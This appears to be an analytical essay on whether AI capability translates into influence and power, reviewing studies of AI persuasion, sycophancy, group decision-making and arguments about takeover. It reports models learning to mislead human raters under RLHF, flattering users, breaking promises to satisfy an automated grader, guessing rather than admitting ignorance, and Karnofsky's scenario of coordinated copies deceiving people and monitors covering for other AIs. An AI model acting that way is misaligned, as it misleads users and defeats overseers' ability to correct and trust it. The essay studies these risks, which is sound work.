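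The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This resembles the finding that people who talk longer are more likely to emerge as leaders, whatever their intelligence. An assured tone didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer words of emphasis than the human persuaders, though also fewer expressions of doubt.

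Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only .05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Still, this influence rests partly on a real ability. An AI can find dozens of relevant points in a few seconds, which people can't do, but that is different from being able to be right about the issue. Someone who changes their mind because an AI has given them 37 reasons is responding to how well it argues, and the experiments give little sign that they are also responding to how reliable it is.

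AI also influenced behavior, but its effect on opinions faded. In a fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders had no detectable effect. One conversation therefore gives an AI much less standing than that of a leader, whom people consult repeatedly.

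### Training on approval

Many developers train models partly on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters can't always tell which answers are correct, this training also rewards answers that only seem correct.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve of every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60 + .40 × 40, or 76%. Raising its accuracy to 70% would increase approval to 82%. Approval would also rise to 82% if accuracy stayed at 60% but the wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 55% of them. Nothing in the training process favors the first improvement over the second.

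In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) concluded that an imperfect reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness alone, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, evaluators chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. An AI can therefore become more able without seeming much more able to the people judging it.

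Newer research focuses on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, whether they read hypothetical cases or talked to a model. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the two variables. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and tested whether it kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. People then used the same versions of the model to discuss policy or improve an email.

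| Instructions to the model | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other versions, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one |
| None (the ordinary model) | 60% | Comparison |
| Agree with the user even at the cost of accuracy | 9% | No significant difference from the ordinary model |

Users trusted the most accurate version less than the ordinary one, but showed no detectable loss of trust in the version that abandoned nearly every correct answer. They had almost no chance to see this difference in accuracy, because they were discussing questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard, or getting advice on a complaint about headphones. They therefore mostly rated the model's manner. Each version also had only about 50 users per study, too few to rule out moderate differences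 between the ordinary and the sycophantic models.

A larger set of ratings suggests that heavy flattery reduces trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the support turned into flattery. The reported statistics imply that these differences accounted for less than 3% of the variation in trust. So a developer who wanted only trust would train for tact more than for open flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released at different times and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy.

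During training, a program rather than a person often judges a model's work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined whether models learn to follow the preferences of this automated grader over those of their developers. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. One copy of each version learned, from invented documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

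The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Later in training, behavior depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded.

This is not direct evidence about influence over people, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3. It matters here because a model that follows the grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so a high score doesn't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues could tell them apart only by changing what the models had learned about the grader and checking whether their behavior changed.

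### Where tests expose the gap

Ordinary tests can reward appearance as well. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model gets its best score by answering every question, even if it has to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to remove this incentive. The test contains 6,000 questions in 42 subjects and penalizes a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. When it appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

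Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, the company put this rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but handle the other 40 differently. The first gives wrong answers to about 37 of them, a rate of 92%, and admits ignorance on only three. The second gives wrong answers to about 20, a rate of 51%, and admits ignorance on about 20. Users who check the answers will prefer the second model, but those who can't check will see that the first almost always has an answer while the second fails to answer about one question in five.

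A low rate is not a sign of ability either. In one version of Artificial Analysis's ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A user would need both figures to know how far to trust a model, and can't learn either from a conversation.

### Do groups defer to an AI that is accurate?

The best evidence comes from a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. The players knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they couldn't rely on a developer's reputation.

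In one part of the game, an AI could interrupt a question and answer for the whole team, and if the answer was wrong, the team lost its chance. Teams could silence an AI they distrusted. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to silence it. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team let it play. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AIs, and together they got 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, although 73% of the decisions came later than was ideal.

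In another part, teams first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AIs' suggestions with explanations and confidence scores. They had to judge each suggestion as well as the AI's record, and the explanations could mislead them. The features that predicted a correct suggestion, such as coherent reasoning, were not the ones that made players trust it, such as quotations from the question. When players and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right.

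Even so, big mistakes were uncommon. Teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%. But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Over successive rounds, their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%.

These players were skilled, got prompt feedback and had something to lose, so conditions were close to ideal for influence to follow ability. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result from legal work, where reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its errors.

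Agreement among AIs can weaken this kind of checking. In an online experiment with 348 people, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that advice from a small panel of AIs led to more accurate decisions than advice from one, but a larger panel brought no further benefit. People relied too much on a panel that agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Several copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached a conclusion independently.

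### When there is no right answer

If nothing can show who is right, manner may matter more. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, each time with a random partner. There was no correct description, but groups gradually settled on a shared one. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents contributed about 61% of the words in the final descriptions.

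The researchers then changed the agents' behavior and ability separately. They measured influence by dividing the agents' share of the group's final concepts by their share of its words, so a value above 1 means the agents shaped the group's ideas more than its vocabulary.

| Agents making up a third of the group | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.60 |
| Instructions to adopt partners' expressions | 0.34 |
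| Instructions to keep to their own expressions | 1.30 |
| A smaller, weaker model | 0.46 |

Replacing the model with a weaker one reduced this measure by about a quarter, while telling the original model to be stubborn more than doubled it. Persistence therefore had a larger effect than ability. The exact ratios are less reliable than this ranking, because stubborn agents made it harder for the groups to agree and the groups were small.

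A group can also trust a discussion more while an AI is steering it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the amounts for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions that produced these shifts. They preferred facilitated discussions mainly because they seemed more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal.

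An AI facilitator can also help a group find the right answer when there is one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member had some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. The AI, which didn't know who the best candidate was, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose correctly in 56.5% of groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one. The AI was useful because it helped people use what they already knew, so a group may be right to follow an AI's guidance on how to discuss a question even when the AI can't answer it.

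### Influence without a reputation

Some of AI's effects on groups don't depend on people thinking it is capable. In an experiment with 905 people, Yan, Han and colleagues (*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) placed undisclosed AI teammates in three-person online groups. Supportive AIs improved the quality of discussion, while argumentative ones lowered it and made members feel less safe speaking up. People were poor at detecting which teammates were AIs, and the effects remained when the researchers controlled for detection accuracy.

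Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found that AI assistants affected the words people used with one another and what they paid attention to, even when the assistant had limited capacity or users reported little trust in it. This influence seems to come from exposure alone, so neither measured nor perceived ability would predict it. It is also a weak form of influence, because a team can borrow an assistant's vocabulary without accepting its advice.

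Perceived competence does, however, affect whether people see an AI as a leader. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants often described a highly competent AI teammate that took the initiative as dominant or boss-like. They saw an equally competent one that waited for instructions as a subordinate, and an incompetent one that took the initiative as a subordinate who was still learning. Initiative made the AI look like a leader only when it was also good at the work, so participants were not simply responding to an assertive manner.

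Merely describing an AI as competent has much less effect. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), an AI manager chose the best player in a game. Among participants it did not choose, describing the AI as competent accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in ratings of its leadership, competence and trustworthiness. Among those it chose, the description affected only the leadership ratings, and only slightly.

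The label "AI" can be a disadvantage at first. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played an AI in some three-person teams. Teammates initially rated the supposed AI lower on leadership than a human in the same role, and teams that believed they had an AI member performed worse. By the third session the difference in leadership ratings was negligible, which suggests that teammates had begun to judge the player by its actions.

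## Does the finding make a capable AI less likely to gain power?

People who score higher on intelligence tests are only slightly more likely to become leaders. If the same were true of machines, an AI could reason far better than any living person and still have little influence over what people do. Several writers on AI risk have made similar arguments, and some cite data on real leaders.

### The case for reassurance

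In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman question the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals overpower humanity. They accept that future AI will process information better than people do, but doubt that this would make it a much better leader. Their evidence is the Swedish conscription data from Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
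|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Every group of leaders scored lower but earned more than every group of professionals. The scores are Barak and Edelman's own conversions, which are slightly lower for mayors and members of parliament than the study's. If skill at processing information were the key to leading companies or countries, they write, "we would expect CEOs and leaders to come from the top 0.1%", or about 3 standard deviations above average.

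Barak and Edelman think chaos limits how much intelligence helps with long-term plans. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting data keep growing. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, data a thousand times as precise would extend the useful forecast by only ten doublings, or about 20 days. They expect business and politics to behave similarly, so that beyond some point in the future a brilliant strategist predicts no better than someone with a few sound rules of thumb.

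They also expect training to favor short tasks. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% risk of a dead end, then 36% of attempts at a 20-step task will earn the reward, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task will. But this obstacle shrinks quickly as systems become more reliable. With a 1% risk per step, 37% of the 100-step attempts would succeed.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI that wanted to take over would face people who, like that chief executive, had AI help, and Barak and Edelman doubt it would have much of an advantage.

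The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people plainly aren't the most intelligent: "The physicists are not running the world." He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

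In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also separate intelligence from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment." They argue that power, not intelligence, matters for AI's effects. They base this on how technology has increased humanity's power, not on data about leaders. In an interview summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor adds that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they can wield power.

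Together, these points make a stronger argument than the Swedish data alone. People grant leadership to those they trust, test scores have little to do with whom they trust, and extra reasoning ability improves long-term strategy less and less. If so, a more capable AI would be a better engineer or scientist but not much closer to being in charge.

### What the Swedish scores leave open

Barak and Edelman's 0.1% benchmark is so demanding that even a strong link between intelligence and leadership would fall short of it. Large-firm chief executives are so rare that, on a single scale of leadership, they would stand about 3.9 standard deviations above average. For their typical intelligence to be 3 standard deviations above average, intelligence and leadership would have to correlate at about 3 / 3.9, or .77, which is as high as the correlation between two American tests of academic ability.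 A correlation of .50 would make intelligence a major cause of leadership if the link were causal, but it would put the typical chief executive's intelligence only 1.95 standard deviations above average, well short of the top 0.1%. By the same method, the 0.85 in the table implies a correlation of only about .22, so Barak and Edelman are right that the link is modest.

Doctors' high scores also reflect how medical schools admit students more than how much intelligence medicine requires. Medical schools select on grades and exams, while voters and company boards don't. If boards ignored intelligence entirely, chief executives would score about the same as the people they were chosen from, even if smarter executives ran firms much better.

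The table therefore covers who gets the job, not who does it well, which is the subject of the claim about chaos. Barak and Edelman address this in a footnote, arguing that companies spend so much on chief executives that they would already be hiring smarter ones if it paid. That is reasonable, but it assumes that boards can tell which executives cause good results. In Judge and colleagues' meta-analysis, leaders' intelligence correlated less strongly with people's opinions of them than with their groups' results, so companies may undervalue intelligence without noticing.

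Chaos doesn't rule out a lasting advantage either. It limits plans made years in advance, but a leader can revise a plan every week. Suppose a strategist has a 56% chance of winning each of 101 contests, which is about the edge that a higher test score gives in leader emergence. If the contests are independent, the strategist has about an 89% chance of winning most of them. Real contests aren't independent, since an early defeat can end a career and rivals learn from their losses, but a small edge can still matter a great deal to someone who can use it repeatedly.

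### Minds outside the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that nerds don't run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they reply that by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that expects much faster progress, makes the same point by noting that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there is no clear answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

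The statistics support part of this reply, because range restriction keeps a correlation low among people who are much alike. Suppose intelligence has the same effect on leadership as it does among people, where the correlation is .25, but minds vary ten times as much in intelligence. By the formula for range restriction, the correlation would rise to

(.25 × 10) / √(1 + .25² × (10² − 1)) ≈ .93

Intelligence would then explain most of the differences in leadership, although a given improvement in it would matter no more than before.

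But this calculation assumes that the straight line continues, and nobody has evidence for that. For an AI 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, extending the line would predict leadership 5 standard deviations above average (20 × .25), a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. Extending Simonton's model, in which people can't follow someone too far above them, would give the AI no followers. The two predictions contradict each other because the research on people that they extend stops long before 20 standard deviations.

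It isn't clear what "20 standard deviations" would mean, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, and nobody has an IQ of 400. A model that answered all fifty Wonderlic questions correctly would get the top score, and so would a model a thousand times as capable.

An AI may also differ from people in ways that people hardly differ from one another. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches to match one neuron firing, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do more than a year of human thinking in an hour. They offer this as a comparison, not a forecast. No leader has had such an advantage, so studies of leaders can't show how much it would help.

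Simonton's assumption that able leaders don't simplify what they say is even less plausible for an AI, which can explain the same plan differently to each listener. People may also be able to check a plan they couldn't have devised. Barak and Edelman themselves note that verifying a solution is generally easier than finding one, and that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although physicists took generations to discover it.

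On the other hand, the comparison with mice is weaker evidence than it seems. Humans didn't gain power over mice by persuading them to follow, whereas the leadership data are about people choosing whom to follow. The comparison also ignores how much people learn from one another. Barak and Edelman argue that the ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the difference in intelligence between individual humans and chimpanzees. Newton, for example, achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was smarter.

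That qualification may not be very reassuring, since AIs can share knowledge too. One reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could work toward the same goal. They would not need to win one another's trust as people do.

The human data therefore can't show whether a superhuman AI would gain power. Political theory doesn't answer the question either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines authority when one side is radically more capable than the other, and says that earlier work on AI doesn't engage governance theory at that level of capability. The finding is more relevant to AIs with roughly human abilities, though even they differ from people in speed and number.

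### Able at appearing able

Perceived intelligence predicts leadership well, so an AI might gain influence by learning to seem intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that social skill comes from the brain just as book learning does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might have.

This reply is right that persuasion takes cognitive work, but the leadership data cover only reasoning as measured by a test. If "intelligence" also includes charm, timing and political judgment, the low correlation no longer applies. But saying that intelligence brings power is then less informative, because the definition already includes many of the skills that win it, as Patel's example of Stalin shows. The important question is whether training that makes an AI better at reasoning also makes it better at winning people over, and Patel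 doubts that learning to code helps much with that.

The evidence on people suggests that appearing able doesn't require unusual general ability. Test scores correlate only about .3 with perceived intelligence, and overconfident people seem competent even when they aren't. Suppose influence depends entirely on reputation, with a weight of .60. Raising someone's real ability by one standard deviation would then raise their reputation by .30 standard deviations and their influence by .18 (.30 × .60). A rival one standard deviation less able could make up the difference by improving their reputation by .30 standard deviations in some other way, such as speaking more fluently.

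These figures come from studies of people and are only a rough guide to AI, but experiments with AI suggest a similar pattern. Telling AI agents to be stubborn increased their influence on a group's ideas more than using a better model did. Small models also became more persuasive when another model predicted which of their replies would persuade most and those replies were used. A mediocre system that writes at length and never admits doubt could therefore gain more influence than it deserves, even without seeking power.

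This possibility undermines the reassuring argument, though the argument's critics seldom emphasize it. If influence depends only loosely on ability, an AI with limited ability may still gain a lot of influence. This danger differs from a takeover, because people who follow an unreliable AI may make many bad decisions even if the AI never gains lasting control over anything.

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, citing how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. These examples apply less well to adults, who can follow an argument and change their minds because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict more specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think human performance in both areas is already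 close to the limit set by randomness.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on persuasive skill to be at the human level. The best persuader in a village of 100 is less impressive than the best in a city of a million, and someone who knew only the village could easily mistake its best for the limit. If persuasive skill followed a bell curve, the best of 100 people would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of everyone alive about 6.4. The best would keep improving as the population grew, so today's best can't be the maximum. But the example doesn't show how much extra persuasion the additional skill would produce, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

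Recent experiments count partly against their prediction. In text, AI changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did and raised more in donations than professional fundraisers. But giving a few pence to Save the Children is a small sacrifice that many donors probably approved of afterward, and the AI lost its advantage over practiced debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled person at talking people into something they will seriously regret.

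Being visibly clever may also work against an AI. The forum post *Intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that voters often don't want a scheming strategist as leader, because they can more easily verify that someone with simple principles will serve their interests. An AI that understood this might do better to appear modest and predictable than brilliant. Research on perceived intelligence provides little evidence about this strategy, which relies on seeming trustworthy rather than intelligent.

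### Power without being chosen

People can be influenced by an adviser they would never choose as leader. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also describes news reports that AI might have produced the formula behind American tariffs, because four popular models recommended the same calculation. If so, a model influenced world trade by answering someone's question, though the government denied that AI produced the formula.

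People can use AI without deferring to it. A doctor, for example, may consult a model only to check for something overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff formula from AI in one session. The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

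Consultation can add up to considerable influence because copies of one model tend to lean the same way. Suppose a thousand human advisers each push their clients' decisions in a random direction, typically by 10 points on some scale. Their average push will be only about 10 / √1000, or 0.3 points. A thousand copies of a model with a 10-point lean will push every client 10 points in the same direction. Each client may find the adviser only moderately useful and never see the combined effect.

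*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the balance of power, calls influence over what people accept as fact "epistemic power" and influence over how they interpret those facts "narrative power". It finds that AI's power is currently most obvious in these two forms. Epistemic power also contributes to other kinds of power, for example when officials use an AI's summary of the evidence to set policy.

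Companies can give an AI more power by delegating work to it. The finding about human leaders may be a poor guide to this kind of power, even at ordinary levels of ability. Buyers of AI can look up how models perform on tests, whereas nobody publishes candidates' intelligence scores before an election. Measured ability may therefore affect which AI gets deployed more than it affects which person becomes leader. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in normal capitalist ways. Their customers would only need to like the price and wouldn't have to judge the AI's intelligence.

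All this influence still depends on consent. At least at first, people can stop asking for advice, change suppliers or take a task back. But a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work may find it very expensive to do without the AI. Kapoor is right that people and institutions have to make choices before AI gains this kind of power, but they usually make these choices separately and for local reasons, without anyone having to decide how much power AI should have overall.

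Holden Karnofsky asks in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, whether AIs with only human-level ability could overthrow humanity if they coordinated. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that the copies could earn money, buy more computers, break into other systems and eventually build weapons.

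Karnofsky's argument doesn't need superhuman charm or strategy, so Barak and Edelman's doubts about both mostly don't apply to it. Low correlations between intelligence and leadership wouldn't protect people from an army, whether or not its soldiers were clever. But the AIs would still rely on people early on. People would have to deploy them widely, and the AIs might recruit human allies by deception, threats or promises, for instance to rent servers that the authorities wouldn't think to shut down. At that stage, it would matter whom people trust and how well they can check what an AI tells them.

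Barak and Edelman answer that people would have AI on their side too. Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't help if the AIs that people rely on for defense joined the other AIs. The disagreement is then about whether AIs would have goals that conflict with people's and could coordinate in secret, rather than about whether intelligence brings influence. Karnofsky assumes that they would and leaves the reasons for another essay, so his scenario shows what such AIs could do but not how likely the scenario is.

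### Evidence that would favor each side

The reassuring argument depends on ability increasing influence much less than it increases technical success. More success in mathematics or programming would be little evidence either way, since Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at technical work. Researchers could test the argument by comparing the persuasiveness of models that differ in ability but have the same fine-tuning, write equally long replies and take equally long to answer. If persuasiveness leveled off near that of the best human persuaders, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but if it kept rising with ability, they would be wrong about where it levels off.

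Forecasting is a similar test, provided the model can't already know the answers. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) identifies such prior knowledge as the main obstacle and describes recent work that avoids it, for example by using events from after a model's training. The type of question also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that a sports result may be largely random, whereas a sufficiently brilliant forecaster might know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. A model that only matched the best human teams on sports and elections could still be far better than they are on questions like the one about jobs.

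Barak and Edelman's comparison of two firms would also make a good experiment. Researchers could run many simulated companies for several simulated years, some led by an AI and others by a person with AI advisers, and give both kinds the same models for technical work. If the human-led companies did about as well, and kept doing so as the models improved, that would strongly support the claim that strategy has diminishing returns. A growing gap in favor of the AI-led companies would count heavily against it.

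None of these tests would reveal much about power that doesn't need consent. It would be more useful to see what happens when people try to take authority back. If organizations regularly reduced an AI's role after it made mistakes, as the trivia teams did when they silenced unreliable teammates, that would be some evidence that people can still take back the influence they grant. It would be a bad sign if organizations had to keep using AIs they no longer trusted in order to operate, or if AIs acquired money or computer access that nobody had given them.

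The most informative evidence may be how AIs behave when they monitor other AIs. People could use monitors to restrain a system more capable than any person if the monitors reliably reported misconduct, even by copies of themselves. If the monitors instead covered for other AIs, Karnofsky's scenario would be a concern even with AIs no more intelligent than people.
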